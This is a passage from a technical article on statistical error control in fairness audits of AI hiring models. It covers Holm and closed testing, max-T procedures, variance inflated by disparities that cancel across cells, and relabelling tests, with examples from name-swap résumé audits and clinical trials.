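| Nursing jobs | 42 | 33 | −1.8 | 0.36 | – | No |
| Black women, nursing | 26 | 19 | −2.3 | 0.37 | – | No |
| Black men, nursing | 16 | 14 | −1.0 | 0.86 | – | No |

Without correction, the auditor would flag six slices. Bonferroni flags two, because it compares every p-value with 0.0056. Holm also flags Black men in software, whose p-value of 0.0066 is below Holm's third limit. Holm's first limit equals Bonferroni's and the later ones are looser, so Holm never flags fewer slices than Bonferroni.

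The estimated disparity for Black women in software is almost as large as the one for Black men in software, but the audit flags only the men's disparity, mainly because it has 300 résumés for the men and 200 for the women.

Hochberg's procedure uses the same limits as Holm's but starts from the largest p-value. At the first p-value below its limit, it flags that slice and every slice with a smaller p-value. It flags everything that Holm flags and sometimes more. However, according to the FDA, it usually controls the FWER when the tests are positively correlated but fails for some negatively correlated tests. Negative correlations can arise in fairness audits, for instance when the auditor compares both women and men with the overall average, so Holm is the safer default.

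### Closed testing

Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel introduced *closed testing* in 1976. It considers every combination of nulls. A combination is the hypothesis that all the nulls in it are true. Three nulls H₁, H₂ and H₃ give seven combinations: each null alone, three pairs and all three together. For each combination, the auditor chooses a *local test* that wrongly rejects it with probability at most α. She rejects H₁ only if the local tests reject every combination that contains H₁.

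The proof of strong control uses H_T, the combination of all the true nulls, which is true because every null in it is true. The auditor can reject a true null only after rejecting every combination that contains it, including H_T. A false finding therefore requires a false rejection of H_T, which happens with probability at most α.

The auditor doesn't need to know which combination is H_T, because she has a valid local test for every combination. The proof holds however the tests depend on each other. Every procedure with strong control has an equivalent closed test, as *Optimizing subgroup selection in two‐stage adaptive enrichment and umbrella designs* notes, so the auditor can consider only closed tests without excluding any of those procedures.

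The drawback is the number of combinations, which is 2⁹ − 1 = 511 for nine nulls. Holm's procedure avoids testing them all when the local tests are Bonferroni tests, in which the auditor rejects a combination of *k* nulls if the smallest of their p-values is at most α/*k*. The explanation uses the sorted p-values, p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_*m*.

- The null with p₁ has the smallest p-value in every combination it belongs to. The strictest limit it faces is α/*m*, for the combination of all *m* nulls. Closed testing therefore rejects it exactly when p₁ ≤ α/*m*, which is Holm's first step.
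- Once p₁ has passed, the auditor can reject every combination that contains the first null. For the second null, that leaves combinations of at most *m* − 1 nulls in which p₂ is the smallest p-value. The strictest limit is α/(*m* − 1), which is Holm's second step.
- If p₂ exceeds that limit, the combination of all *m* − 1 remaining nulls survives. Each of them belongs to it, so closed testing can't reject any of them, and Holm stops.

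The same reasoning applies at every later step. Holm's procedure therefore strongly controls the family-wise error rate under any dependence, and the auditor makes at most nine comparisons instead of 511.

Any valid local test preserves the FWER guarantee, but the choice affects how many real disparities an auditor finds. For trials with patient subgroups, Friede, Stallard and Parsons (2019), in *Seamless phase II/III clinical trials using early outcomes*, list Bonferroni, Simes's modification of it, and the Spiessens–Debois test, which uses the correlation between overlapping groups. Simes's test applies only to a whole set of nulls, so Hommel (1988), in *A stagewise rejective multiple test procedure based on a modified Bonferroni test*, used closed testing to extend it to individual nulls.

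### Two slices and their union

Closed testing is most useful when the nulls are logically connected, as they are for overlapping slices. The simplest case has two disjoint slices, A and B, and their union. In the résumé audit these could be the 500 nursing résumés, the 500 software résumés and everybody. The two-sided average nulls are

- H_A: d_A = 0
- H_B: d_B = 0
- H_U: w_A × d_A + w_B × d_B = 0

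where both shares, w_A and w_B, are positive. If H_A and H_B are true, the weighted average is zero and H_U is true. If H_A and H_U are true, then w_B × d_B = 0, so H_B is true as well. The same argument with A and B exchanged shows that H_B and H_U force H_A. Any two true nulls therefore force the third, which leaves five possibilities:

| Disparities | True nulls |
|---|---|
| Zero in A and in B | All three |
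| Zero in A only | H_A |
| Zero in B only | H_B |
| Nonzero in both, and cancelling | H_U |
| Nonzero in both, and not cancelling | None |

Cancellation is exactly the case in which only the union's null is true. There is no case with two true nulls.

This reduces the seven combinations to four, because each pair of nulls is the same hypothesis as all three together, the *global null* that neither slice has a disparity. The auditor first tests the global null at 5%. If she rejects it, she can test H_A, H_B and H_U at 5% each with no further correction, because at most one of them can still be true. The similar two-step procedure in the first section had only weak control because the nine-slice audit lacked the logical connection that gives strong control here.

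Suppose the model favours Black-named copies of nursing résumés and disfavours Black-named copies of software résumés:

| Slice | White-named copy only | Black-named copy only | Disparity (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 26 | 49 | +4.6 | 0.011 |
| Software | 47 | 28 | −3.8 | 0.037 |
| Everybody | 73 | 77 | +0.4 | 0.81 |

Holm flags nursing, because 0.011 is below 0.05/3 ≈ 0.017, but not software, because 0.037 is above 0.05/2 = 0.025. The closed test uses the same p-values and flags both of these opposite disparities, while still controlling the family-wise error rate. Its Bonferroni local test rejects the global null, since 0.011 is below 0.017, and software's 0.037 then only has to be below the uncorrected limit of 0.05. Holm's second limit is stricter because it allows for two remaining true nulls, which is impossible here once one null is false.

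This structure also arises in trials that compare three treatments in pairs, where A = B and B = C imply A = C. Pairwise comparison of groups is the most common use of closed testing, according to *Closed testing using surrogate hypotheses with restricted alternatives*.

The nulls in larger families are less closely connected. Goeman and Solari describe Shaffer's 1986 version of Holm's procedure, which divides α by the largest number of nulls that could still be true after the rejections so far. In the nine-slice résumé audit, at most five nulls can be true once one is false. If the model has a disparity in a single cell, the nulls are true for the three other cells and the two slices that exclude it. The pattern of +6 and −4 disparities in the previous section also has five true nulls: both genders, both job types and everybody. After her first flag, the auditor can therefore use a limit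 of 0.05/5 = 1% instead of Holm's 0.63%. This doesn't change which slices she flags in the nine-slice table, because the smallest p-value that Holm doesn't flag is 2%.

The logic also changes if the nulls allow a tolerance. Suppose the auditor tolerates 5 points in either direction and the true disparities are +4 in nursing and −8 in software. The overall disparity is −2, so the nursing and overall nulls are true but the software null is false. Two true nulls no longer imply that the third is true, so the auditor needs a separate local test for the nursing and overall pair.

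One-sided nulls have the same effect. Suppose the null is that the model doesn't disfavour Black-named applicants on average, and the disparities are +5 in nursing and −5 in software. The nulls for nursing and for everybody are then true, and the null for software is false. Rosenblum, Liu and Yen (2013), in *Optimal Tests of Treatment Effects for the Overall Population and Two Subpopulations*, study this family in trials, where the one-sided null is that a treatment has no average benefit. They warn that a procedure can have the right error rate when the treatment has no effect anywhere but a much higher one when the treatment benefits only one subpopulation. An auditor who applied the shortcut for exact two-sided nulls to one-sided nulls would risk the same increase in error rate.

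### Correlation and max-T procedures

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible dependence between tests, but the dependence is usually much more favourable when overlapping slices are compared with a separate reference, such as the White-named copies in the résumé audit. For example, the slices of Black women and of software jobs each contain 500 résumés and share 200. Each shared résumé has a weight of 1/500 in both averages. If résumé outcomes are independent with variance σ², the covariance of the two averages is 200 × σ²/500². Dividing this by the variance of each average, σ²/500, gives a correlation of 0.4.

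The correlation is stronger when one slice contains the other, and it then equals the square root of the ratio of their sizes. For example, the software slice has a correlation of √(500/1,000) ≈ 0.71 with the slice containing everybody. Disjoint slices have a correlation of zero if their cases are independent.

In the family of tests for nursing, software and everybody, the first two statistics determine the third, but Bonferroni still corrects for three tests. If the model has no disparities and the estimates are approximately normal, the actual FWER is about 4.1% instead of 5%.

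A *max-T procedure* removes this excess caution by using the joint distribution of the statistics. For each slice, the auditor divides the estimated disparity by its standard error to get a statistic T. She then finds the critical value *c* that the largest sampling error exceeds only 5% of the time:

P(largest |estimate − true disparity| / standard error ≥ *c*) = α

In *single-step* max-T, the auditor flags every slice with |T| ≥ *c*. If a slice's null is true, its true disparity is zero and |T| is just the size of its sampling error. A false flag therefore requires a sampling error of size *c* or more in at least one slice. Because *c* is based on the maximum over all slices, this has probability at most α. The procedure therefore gives strong control, provided the auditor has the right joint distribution.

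For nursing, software and everybody, *c* is about 2.32, compared with 2.39 for Bonferroni. The auditor can therefore flag a slice when its p-value is below 2.05%, instead of 1.67%.

The *step-down* version flags the slice with the largest |T| if it reaches *c*, removes that slice, recalculates the critical value from the maximum over the remaining slices, and repeats. The critical value falls because a maximum over fewer slices tends to be smaller. The FWER still doesn't exceed 5%. Just before the first false flag, every flagged slice has a real disparity, so all the slices with true nulls are still in the maximum. The critical value at that point is therefore at least as high as the one for those slices alone, which their sampling errors reach at most 5% of the time.

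Goeman and Solari prove a general version of this argument that also covers Holm and closed testing. Their proof requires two conditions. First, an auditor who has rejected exactly the false nulls must have at most a 5% chance of a false rejection at the next step. Second, rejecting more nulls must never make the limit for a remaining null stricter.

A larger example comes from ACTG 175, a trial of HIV treatments. *ATHOS* (Wang, 2026) forms a family of subgroups from all participants, the two levels of each of eleven baseline variables, and every combination of two levels from different variables. After small subgroups are removed, 221 remain. At a one-sided level of 2.5%, Holm's first critical value is 3.69. The average correlation between the subgroups is 0.27, and accounting for the correlations lowers the critical value to 3.48, the same as for about 100 independent tests.

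Lowering the critical value from 3.69 to 3.48 means an auditor needs about 9% fewer cases for an 80% chance of detecting a given disparity in one particular slice. But the 221 subgroups still require the same correction as 100 independent ones, so testing hundreds of slices requires a large correction even when they overlap.

This calculation needs only the sizes of the subgroups and their overlaps, so researchers can do it before seeing any outcomes. Wang recommends it for planning rather than testing because, when treatment effects differ, the correlations also depend on how much outcomes vary in each part of the population.

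In practice the auditor has to estimate the joint distribution, which makes the guarantee approximate. In *Model-based simultaneous inference for multiple subgroups and multiple endpoints*, Vogel, Schaarschmidt and colleagues (2020) tested a method that estimates the correlations from the data. They simulated trials of 20 to 500 patients, with two subgroups and the total population. With few patients, the error rate exceeded the 5% limit when they used a normal distribution. It was close to 5% at all sample sizes when they used a *t* distribution, which has heavier tails, with degrees of freedom specific to each subgroup's model.

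Another option is *resampling*, which generates many artificial data sets that satisfy the null and records the largest statistic in each. The FDA says that resampling gains more power as the correlation increases, but that its assumptions are hard to check in small samples. It also warns that the error rate may rise if the shape of the data differs between the groups being compared. With few slices and little overlap, Holm may be the better choice, because resampling can add only a little power and Holm's guarantee doesn't depend on an estimated correlation.

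### A simulation with overlapping identities

An and Kim measured the effect of overlap by simulating biased exam questions, the differential item functioning (DIF) problem from the previous section. In each run, 1,000 test-takers sat a 20-question exam. Each had a high or low income and belonged to one of three racial groups: Black, White and Other. High-income Black and high-income White test-takers together made up about a third of the total, and the researchers varied the split between them from almost all Black to almost all White. The other four combinations of income and race each made up about a sixth of the total.

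They then checked the first question for bias with three comparisons: Black with White, low-income with high-income, and Black low-income with White high-income. Each comparison used a Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares the odds of a correct answer between two groups of test-takers with similar total scores. The same people appear in several comparisons, so the results are dependent. Two independent tests at the 5% level would both give a false flag 0.25% of the time, but pairs that included the combined comparison both gave false flags much more often.

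In the first set of simulations, no question was biased, so every flag was false. Without correction, the FWER was above 5%. With Bonferroni, it was consistently below 5% and fell further as the White and high-income groups overlapped more. With three independent tests, Bonferroni's error rate would have been 4.9%. These results support the concern that Bonferroni wastes power on overlapping groups, but contradict the claim that dependence makes the correction invalid.

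The researchers' alternative is a *parametric bootstrap*. It works as follows:

1. Fit a statistical model that predicts the chance of a correct answer to the first question from a test-taker's ability.
2. Use the model to generate new answers to that question without any bias, leaving each person's race, income and other nineteen answers unchanged.
3. Run the three comparisons on the new data and record the smallest p-value.
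4. Repeat many times. The corrected p-value for a comparison is the fraction of recorded values that are smaller than the observed p-value.

This is the single-step max-T idea with the smallest p-value in place of the largest statistic. Its FWER was about 5% at every level of overlap. Since these simulations had no biased questions, they show only weak control. An auditor would also want to know the error rate when some comparisons have a real bias and others don't.

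In the second set of simulations, the researchers made the first question easier for high-income test-takers, by 0.3 on a scale where ability has a standard deviation of 1, and added no bias by race. The comparison of Black and White test-takers still flagged the question more than 5% of the time when income and race were strongly associated. The question appeared to favour whichever racial group made up most of the high-income test-takers. The combined comparison produced more flags as the White and high-income groups overlapped more. This is the *signal interference* mentioned in the previous section, and Bonferroni doesn't remove it.

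An and Kim dealt with it by including the estimated income bias in the model that generates the artificial answers. They then tested whether the racial gap was larger than the income bias alone would produce. Averaged over all the simulations, the error rate for each comparison without a bias of its own was again about 5%.

This solution requires the researchers to decide in advance which attribute is the source of the bias. If they choose income because its test was significant, they tend to overestimate its effect, and the other tests become too strict. If race and income both cause bias, the estimate for income includes part of the effect of race, so the second test is likely to miss some of race's effect.

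Whether the flags for race were false is also debatable. In the simulated exam, when more White than Black test-takers had high incomes, White test-takers had a better chance of answering the question correctly than equally able Black test-takers. A test of the null that the two groups have equal chances should reject it. The flag is false only as a claim that race makes a difference once income is taken into account. The Mantel–Haenszel p-value is not valid for testing the null that race makes no difference after accounting for income, and dividing the 5% threshold by three can't make it valid.

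Every procedure in this section must be valid for the null the auditor claims to have rejected. Bonferroni and Holm need a valid p-value for each slice, closed testing needs a valid local test for each combination of nulls, and max-T needs the joint distribution of the sampling errors under the model's real disparities. In the example of nursing, software and everybody, an auditor who reports on average nulls needs a test of H_U that wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time when the disparities are +5 and −5, as well as when both are zero.

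## Why cancelling disparities can break the error guarantee

One common test of an average null does not stay valid when a model's disparities cancel. Luschei and Brannath (*Statistics in Medicine*, August 2026; first released November 2025) showed this for clinical trials with overlapping patient groups. In one of their examples, a procedure designed to limit the FWER to 2.5% had an actual rate of 18% to 19%.

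The test comes from *analysis of variance* (ANOVA), which models each patient's outcome as an average for that patient's cell and treatment, plus random noise. For each slice, the test statistic is the average outcome under the new treatment minus the average under the control, divided by the standard error. This standard error measures only the noise within cells and treats the number of patients in each cell as fixed. In most trials, those numbers depend partly on who happens to enrol. This chance variation makes no difference when the treatment has no effect in any cell, but it matters when opposite effects cancel.

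### How random cell counts change a slice's average

Take the earlier example in which a third of a firm's Black women applicants want nursing jobs and two thirds want software jobs. The Black-named copies get 20 percentage points more callbacks in nursing and 10 points fewer in software, so the slice's disparity is zero. An auditor who draws 300 of these applicants at random should expect 100 from nursing, but that number has a standard deviation of about 8. Suppose she draws 110 from nursing and 190 from software. Even if she measured the disparity in each cell perfectly, her average for the slice would be

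(110 × 0.20 − 190 × 0.10) / 300 = +0.01,

a disparity of 1 point that does not exist in the population. If neither cell had a disparity, the mix of applicants could not have this effect.

The size of the problem follows from a short calculation. Suppose the auditor draws *n* cases at random, of which n_c fall in cell c, and let e_c be her estimate of that cell's disparity d_c. Her estimate for the slice is

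Σ (n_c/n) × e_c = Σ (n_c/n) × (e_c − d_c) + Σ (n_c/n) × d_c.

The part with e_c − d_c is noise within cells. Its variance is s²/n, where s² is the variance of a single case's result within its cell, averaged over the cells and weighted by their shares. In a name audit, a case's result is the difference between the answers to the two copies of a résumé.

The remaining part, Σ (n_c/n) × d_c, is the average disparity for the mix of cells that she happened to draw. It's the same as giving every sampled case the disparity of its cell and averaging over the cases. Under the average null, these values have a mean of zero in the population, and their variance is

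t² = Σ w_c × d_c².

Their average over *n* cases therefore has variance t²/n. The two parts are uncorrelated, because the noise within cells averages to zero whatever the counts are, so the estimate's total variance is (s² + t²)/n. The standard test divides by √(s²/n), as if t² were zero. In large samples its statistic should have a variance of 1, but the variance is actually

1 + t²/s².

A larger sample does not fix this, because s²/n and t²/n shrink at the same rate. A one-sided test at the 2.5% level rejects when its statistic exceeds 1.96. If t² equals s², its true error rate is 8.3%, and the rate approaches 50% as t²/s² grows.

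Economists found the same missing term in randomized experiments. Bugni, Canay and Shaikh (2018), in *Inference under Covariate-Adaptive Randomization with Multiple Treatments*, studied experiments that sort participants into strata and balance the treatment within each stratum. A common analysis uses a regression to estimate a separate effect for every stratum, then averages the effects, weighted by the strata's sizes. They proved that the usual "robust" standard errors for this regression omit the variance due to differences between the strata's effects, so the test rejects too often whenever those effects differ. These standard errors are "robust" only in that they allow the noise to vary, but an auditor who selects them in a statistics package could easily think they also protect against cancellation.

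### A trial with three cells

Luschei and Brannath's example has three cells, which contain 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 of the patients and have treatment effects of 0, +4 and −1. The two overlapping slices are all patients and the second and third cells combined. The effects average to zero in both slices. Half of the patients in each cell receive the treatment, and outcomes within a cell have a standard deviation of 0.5.

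Each patient has only one outcome, so the trial compares two halves of the sample, and the within-cell variance of the difference is 4 × 0.5²/n. That makes s² equal to 1. For all patients,

t² = 1/6 × 4² + 2/3 × 1² = 10/3.

In the smaller slice the shares become 1/5 and 4/5, and t² is 16/5 + 4/5 = 4. Luschei and Brannath derive these added variances in their appendix from the distribution of the cell counts. The two statistics therefore have variances of 4.33 and 5 instead of 1.

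The critical value that accounts for the overlap between the slices is about 2.10. With these variances, the statistic for all patients exceeds it about 16% of the time and the statistic for the smaller slice about 17% of the time. At least one of them exceeds it about 18.5% of the time, which agrees with the 18% to 19% that Luschei and Brannath found by simulating trials of 250 to 1,000 patients.

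These treatment effects are unrealistically large, since +4 is eight standard deviations of the outcome. If a treatment instead helped half the patients by half a standard deviation and harmed the other half by as much, t²/s² would be 1/16, and the error rate for a single slice would rise only from 2.5% to 2.9%.

### Error rates in the simulations

Luschei and Brannath also ran a more systematic simulation, with 100 made-up studies of 500 patients and 1,000 simulated trials of each. Every study had two slices, one inside the other, and three cells with random shares. They drew the effect in one cell at random and chose the other effects so that both slices had an average effect of zero, which made any rejection a false finding.

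To vary the amount of cancellation, they drew the first effect from ranges of different widths. The table gives the average FWER for tests at a one-sided 2.5% level, when untreated patients have the same average outcome in every cell:

| Range of the first effect | Standard | Standard with bootstrap | Marginal | Stratified with bootstrap | Random effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 2.55% | 2.64% | 2.49% | 2.66% | 0.98% |
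| −1 to +1 | 6.50% | 2.92% | 1.58% | 3.02% | 0.06% |
| −10 to +10 | 31.45% | 3.37% | 0.33% | 3.93% | 0.01% |

The standard test works when no cell has an effect but fails as the opposite effects grow. The 31.45% comes from effects of up to 20 standard deviations, so it is more a stress test than a forecast for real trials. Effects in the middle row reach two standard deviations, which would still be very large in medicine.

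The simulations also confirm that more data doesn't help the standard test. In the most extreme setting, its error rate was 32.2% with 250 patients, 31.5% with 500 and 31.1% with 1,000. The bootstrapped version's error rate fell from 4.5% to 3.4% to 2.8% over the same sample sizes.

### Alternatives to the standard test

The *bootstrap* keeps the standard statistics but finds a different critical value for them. It works as follows:

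1. Adjust the observed cell averages by the smallest amount that gives every slice an average effect of zero. Opposite effects within a slice can remain.
2. Draw new cell counts at random, using the observed proportions as probabilities.
3. Generate new cell averages from the adjusted values and the new counts, and calculate the statistic for every slice.
4. Record the largest statistic, and repeat many times. The adjusted p-value for a slice is the fraction of recorded values at least as large as the slice's observed statistic.

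The artificial data need both random counts and opposite effects, because the two together produce the missing variance. An and Kim's bootstrap for exam questions has neither, since it keeps the test-takers fixed and generates answers without bias.

Luschei and Brannath's bootstrap guarantees error control only as the sample grows (Wang notes the same of a related bootstrap). With 500 patients, its error rate slightly exceeded the limit whenever effects cancelled. The largest excesses occurred in studies where a cell contained less than 1% of patients, so that cell's effect was estimated from about five people or fewer.

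A *marginal* test estimates the noise from the variance of all outcomes in a slice under each treatment, without separating the cells, so differences between cells count as part of the variance. In these trials, that made the test too conservative. When untreated patients have the same average outcome in every cell, the test adds 2t²/n to the variance where t²/n would be enough. When their averages differ, it also includes those differences, even though treating exactly half of each cell removes their effect on the comparison. Luschei and Brannath tried to reduce the excess by shrinking the estimated cell averages towards each other, but this had almost no effect.

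A *stratified* test estimates the effect in each cell, weights the cells by their observed sizes and adds the missing term to the standard error. Bugni and colleagues study this estimate and correct its variance in essentially the same way. Luschei and Brannath then use the bootstrap to find a joint critical value for all slices.

Finally, a *random-effects* model treats the cells' effects as random draws from a normal distribution. It produced almost no false findings but also very few true ones. Luschei and Brannath attribute this mainly to failures of the fitting algorithm, and probably also to a poor model. The model assumes that the cells' effects change each time someone repeats the study, when only the mix of patients changes.

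The tests also differ in power, which Luschei and Brannath measure as the average proportion of real effects a test finds. With effects between −1 and +1 and equal averages among untreated patients, the standard test found 89.1% of them, its bootstrapped version 88.6%, the stratified test 88.1%, the marginal test 86.9% and the random-effects model 6.4%. Bootstrapping therefore reduces power very little here, although the bootstrapped test gets some of its power from slightly exceeding the error limit. When untreated patients in the three cells averaged 0, 10 and 20, the marginal test's power fell to 3.0%, while the bootstrapped standard test's stayed at 88.6%.

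Luschei and Brannath also applied the tests to resampled data from the sepsis trial mentioned in the first section. They assumed an effect of +1 in patients with both biomarkers and −0.25 in everyone else. The standard test often rejected the null for the overall population, while the bootstrapped, marginal and stratified tests rejected it noticeably less often. The comparison shows that the choice of test can matter with realistic proportions of patients in each cell, but it provides no evidence about the antibiotics because the effects were assumed.

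The ranking of the tests depends on how a trial assigns treatment. All the results so far assume that exactly half of each cell receives the treatment. In the preprint, Luschei and Brannath also simulated trials that in effect assign each patient's treatment by coin flip. In these simulations, only the marginal test kept its error rate near 2.5% in every setting, with a maximum of 2.65%. The bootstrapped tests reached about 4%. The standard test reached 58% even when no cell had a treatment effect, because the treated and untreated groups had different mixes of cells by chance, and outcomes differed greatly between cells.

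The results were very different when two thirds of patients received the treatment in the cells that the slices shared and half did elsewhere, because the mixes then differed systematically. The marginal test's error rate reached 80% and the standard test's reached 99%, while the stratified test's stayed between 2.7% and 3.9%. An auditor who compares real women with real men faces the same problem, as described in the second section, and should estimate the disparity in each cell before averaging.

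### The missing variance in a name audit

The formula 1 + t²/s² applies directly to fairness audits, although Luschei and Brannath did not study them. The audit figures in the rest of this section are calculations for invented examples, not published findings.

In the example with disparities of +20 and −10 points, suppose the name changes answers in only one direction within each cell. In nursing, the model then calls back only the Black-named copy in 20% of pairs and treats the copies alike in the rest, so the variance within the cell is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. In software the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Hence

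s² = 1/3 × 0.16 + 2/3 × 0.09 ≈ 0.113

t² = 1/3 × 0.20² + 2/3 × 0.10² = 0.02.

The statistic has a variance of about 1.18, and a one-sided test at the 2.5% level has an actual error rate of about 3.5%.

The error can be much larger for numeric scores. Suppose the model rates applicants on a scale, the disparities are +1.0 and −0.5 with the same shares, and the difference between the two copies' scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 within each cell. Then s² is 0.25 and t² is 0.5. The table also includes the +6 and −4 pattern from the second section, with the model giving the two copies different answers in 15% of pairs:

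| Cancelling disparities | s² | t² | Variance of the statistic | One-sided error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callbacks, +6 and −4 points | 0.148 | 0.0024 | 1.02 | 2.6% |
| Callbacks, +20 and −10 points | 0.113 | 0.020 | 1.18 | 3.5% |
| Scores, +1.0 and −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 13% |

Yes-or-no outcomes limit how much cancelling disparities can raise the error rate, because a large disparity requires many pairs with different answers, and those pairs also add noise. If no cell's disparity exceeds *D*, the variance of the statistic is at most 1/(1 − *D*), so disparities of up to 20 percentage points can't raise the one-sided error rate above about 4%. Numeric scores have no such limit, because a model could score every Black-named copy in nursing exactly one point higher, which would produce a large disparity with no noise.

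Some methods that make an audit more precise, such as pairing, also make this problem worse. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two language models question by question when both have answered the same questions, because this removes the variation between easy and hard questions. Pairing the two copies of a résumé has the same advantage, but it reduces s² and leaves t² unchanged. In the trial where half the patients gained half a standard deviation and half lost as much, the error rate was 2.9%. In an audit with the same pattern and a correlation of 0.9 between the two copies' scores within each cell, it would be 9.6%.

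Querying the model repeatedly has a similar effect. Miller divides the variance of a score into a part due to which questions the evaluator drew and a part due to randomness in the model's answers. Asking each question several times and averaging the answers reduces only the second part, so it doesn't reduce t², which comes from the choice of cases. In the example with numeric scores, suppose half of the within-cell variance comes from random answers. Averaging many answers per résumé would cut s² from 0.25 to 0.125, and the standard test's error rate would rise from 13% to 19%.

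### Standard errors from the raw paired differences

The remedy for a name audit is simple. The auditor can ignore the cells when she calculates the standard error and use the variance of all the paired differences in the slice. For *n* pairs with differences D₁, …, D_n and mean D̄, Miller's formula is

standard error = √( Σ (D_i − D̄)² / (n − 1) / n ).

This variance already includes the missing term. By the law of total variance, the variance of a randomly drawn difference is the average variance within cells plus the variance between the cells' averages. Under the average null, this sum is s² + t².

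Suppose the auditor draws exactly 100 nursing and 200 software résumés. The model favours the Black-named copy in 20 nursing pairs and the White-named copy in 20 software pairs. The mean difference is zero, and 40 of the 300 squared differences equal 1. The variance is therefore about 40/300 = 0.133, made up of 0.113 within the two occupations and 0.02 between them. The standard error is 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for the standard test.

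Using the raw differences amounts to a marginal test for pairs, but it isn't too conservative, as marginal tests were in the trials. A résumé's general quality affects both copies and drops out of the difference, so average outcomes can vary between cells without inflating the standard error.

McNemar's test, the binomial calculation from the first section, is also valid, because if the average disparity is zero, a randomly drawn pair with different answers is equally likely to favour either copy. This holds whether the cells have no disparities or have disparities that cancel out.

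An auditor is most likely to lose the term when she works from results by cell. She might combine published cell averages and their standard errors, or fit the regression that Bugni and colleagues warn about. They restore the missing variance by adding

Σ (n_c/n) × (e_c − e)²

to the within-cell variance per case, where *e* is the estimate for the whole slice. Noise makes the estimated disparities look more different than they are, so with small cells this correction tends to err on the cautious side. Having results for every case is still better. *evalci* (2026) describes software that calculates paired and grouped standard errors from such results, and observes that researchers still mostly report language-model evaluations without any error bars.

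The raw differences must also be independent. Luschei and Brannath argue that different patients are independent, even when they share a cell's effect, because each patient's cell and outcome are drawn together in a single step. This does not hold when cases enter the sample in groups, such as several questions about one reading passage. For a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for the groups made the standard errors about three times as large. An auditor who reuses job postings or names needs to group the paired differences in the same way.

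### The fault occurs even with one slice

Luschei and Brannath point out that the standard test has the wrong error rate even in a trial with a single slice. The correction for multiple comparisons is therefore not the cause, and changing it can't solve the problem. They say closed testing and step-down procedures have the same problem.

Suppose an audit tests the family of nursing, software and everybody, and the numeric scores have cancelling disparities of +1.0 in nursing and −0.5 in software. Only the null for everybody is true, so the FWER is the probability of rejecting that null. In a large audit, closed testing rejects the global null almost every time and then tests the null for everybody at an uncorrected two-sided 5%. With the standard test's p-value, the FWER is about 26%. Using Bonferroni's limit of 1.67% lowers it only to about 17%.

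Correcting for more comparisons reduces the absolute error rate but makes the relative error worse, because extra variance increases the probability of extreme values by a larger factor further out in the tails. The one-sided Bonferroni limit for 221 slices is about 3.69. In a valid test, the statistic exceeds this limit in about one in 9,000 audits. If the statistic's variance is 3, it does so in about one in 60.

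Switching to the less strict population-wise error rate doesn't help either. Luschei and Brannath (2026) note in *A prediction interval for the population-wise error rate* that the usual normal and *t* distributions are valid only when a treatment's effects have the same direction in all strata. Otherwise, they use a bootstrap.

The standard test is valid if the auditor tests the cell-wise null instead, because under that null there are no opposite effects to cancel. But a rejection is then evidence only against the cell-wise null, so the auditor can't report that Black women are treated differently on average.

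### Random and fixed cell counts

The calculation so far assumes that the auditor draws cases at random from the population she wants to describe. But the designers of a *benchmark*, a standard set of test questions for language models, usually decide how many questions to include on each subject. The cell counts are then fixed, and the right standard error depends on how each cell's share of the benchmark compares with its share of the population.

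If the benchmark's shares match the population's, every benchmark of that design has the same mix, and t² disappears from the sampling variance. The standard test is then correct, and the raw paired differences give a standard error that is too large. At a nominal one-sided level of 2.5%, a test using that standard error would have an actual error rate of about 1.7% in the callback example and 0.03% in the numeric-score example. The error guarantee still holds, but the audit is less likely to detect a real disparity.

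If the benchmark's mix of jobs doesn't match the applicants', neither standard error keeps the false rejection rate under control. Suppose a benchmark contains equal numbers of nursing and software résumés, while the firm's Black women applicants are one third nursing and two thirds software. If the disparity is +20 points in nursing and −10 in software, the benchmark's average converges to +5 points, although the disparity among the firm's applicants is zero. A one-sided standard test would reject the true null hypothesis about 29% of the time with 100 résumés, 69% with 300 and 99% with 1,000. This probability approaches one as the benchmark grows, because more résumés make the estimate more precise without correcting the mix. The 5-point disparity is real for a population with the benchmark's mix, so the finding is false only when applied to the firm.

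Bugni and colleagues discuss a similar disagreement about random and fixed counts. A 2015 textbook by Imbens and Rubin omits a term from the variance of the stratified estimate. Bugni and colleagues trace the term to random variation in the strata's sizes, and suggest that the two results might agree if each stratum made up a constant fraction of the sample.

Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions, because evaluators want to measure a skill rather than performance on one particular list. This is a reasonable description of their goal, but a benchmark whose designers chose the mix of subjects is not a random sample of what users ask. Treating it as one lets the auditor compute a standard error but can't correct a mismatch between the shares of subjects in the benchmark and in users' questions.

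An auditor might object that she knows exactly how many cases she has from each cell, so she has no reason to treat the counts as random. She is right if she also knows the population's shares. She can then weight each cell's disparity by its known share, and the sample's mix no longer affects what she is estimating. The standard error is

√( Σ w_c² × s_c² / n_c ),

where s_c² is the variance of the paired differences within cell c. With 150 résumés from each of the two cells in the callback example, it is 1.96 percentage points. But if she takes the shares from the same sample, her counts are also her estimates of those shares, and the uncertainty in them belongs in the standard error.

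She could also estimate the shares from a separate random sample of *m* real applicants, which adds about t²/m to the variance. The standard error rises to only 2.01 points with 1,000 applicants, but to 2.42 with 100. A mistaken share causes a bias that more résumés can't remove. The disparities in nursing and software differ by 30 points, so overstating nursing's share by 5 percentage points shifts the slice's estimated disparity by 1.5 points.

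## Relabelling tests and the bootstrap protect different claims

With correct standard errors, each slice's test is valid on its own. To benefit from the overlap between slices, a max-T procedure also needs the joint distribution of their statistics. Two common methods approximate this distribution without a model of the outcomes, which Luschei and Brannath's parametric bootstrap requires. A relabelling test shuffles the group labels and is exact for the sharp null. A multiplier bootstrap gives each case a random weight and is approximately correct for the average null.

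### Shuffling the labels

In the résumé audit, every résumé has two answers, one for each name. A relabelling max-T test works as follows:

1. For each slice, divide the estimated disparity by its standard error.
2. Toss a coin for each résumé. On heads, swap the labels on its two answers.
3. Recalculate every slice's statistic from the relabelled answers and record the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 1,999. With the real data included, this gives 2,000 largest values. The critical value is the one that only the top 5% exceed.

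In a clinical trial, step 2 redraws which patients received the treatment, using the trial's own method of randomization, and leaves their outcomes unchanged.

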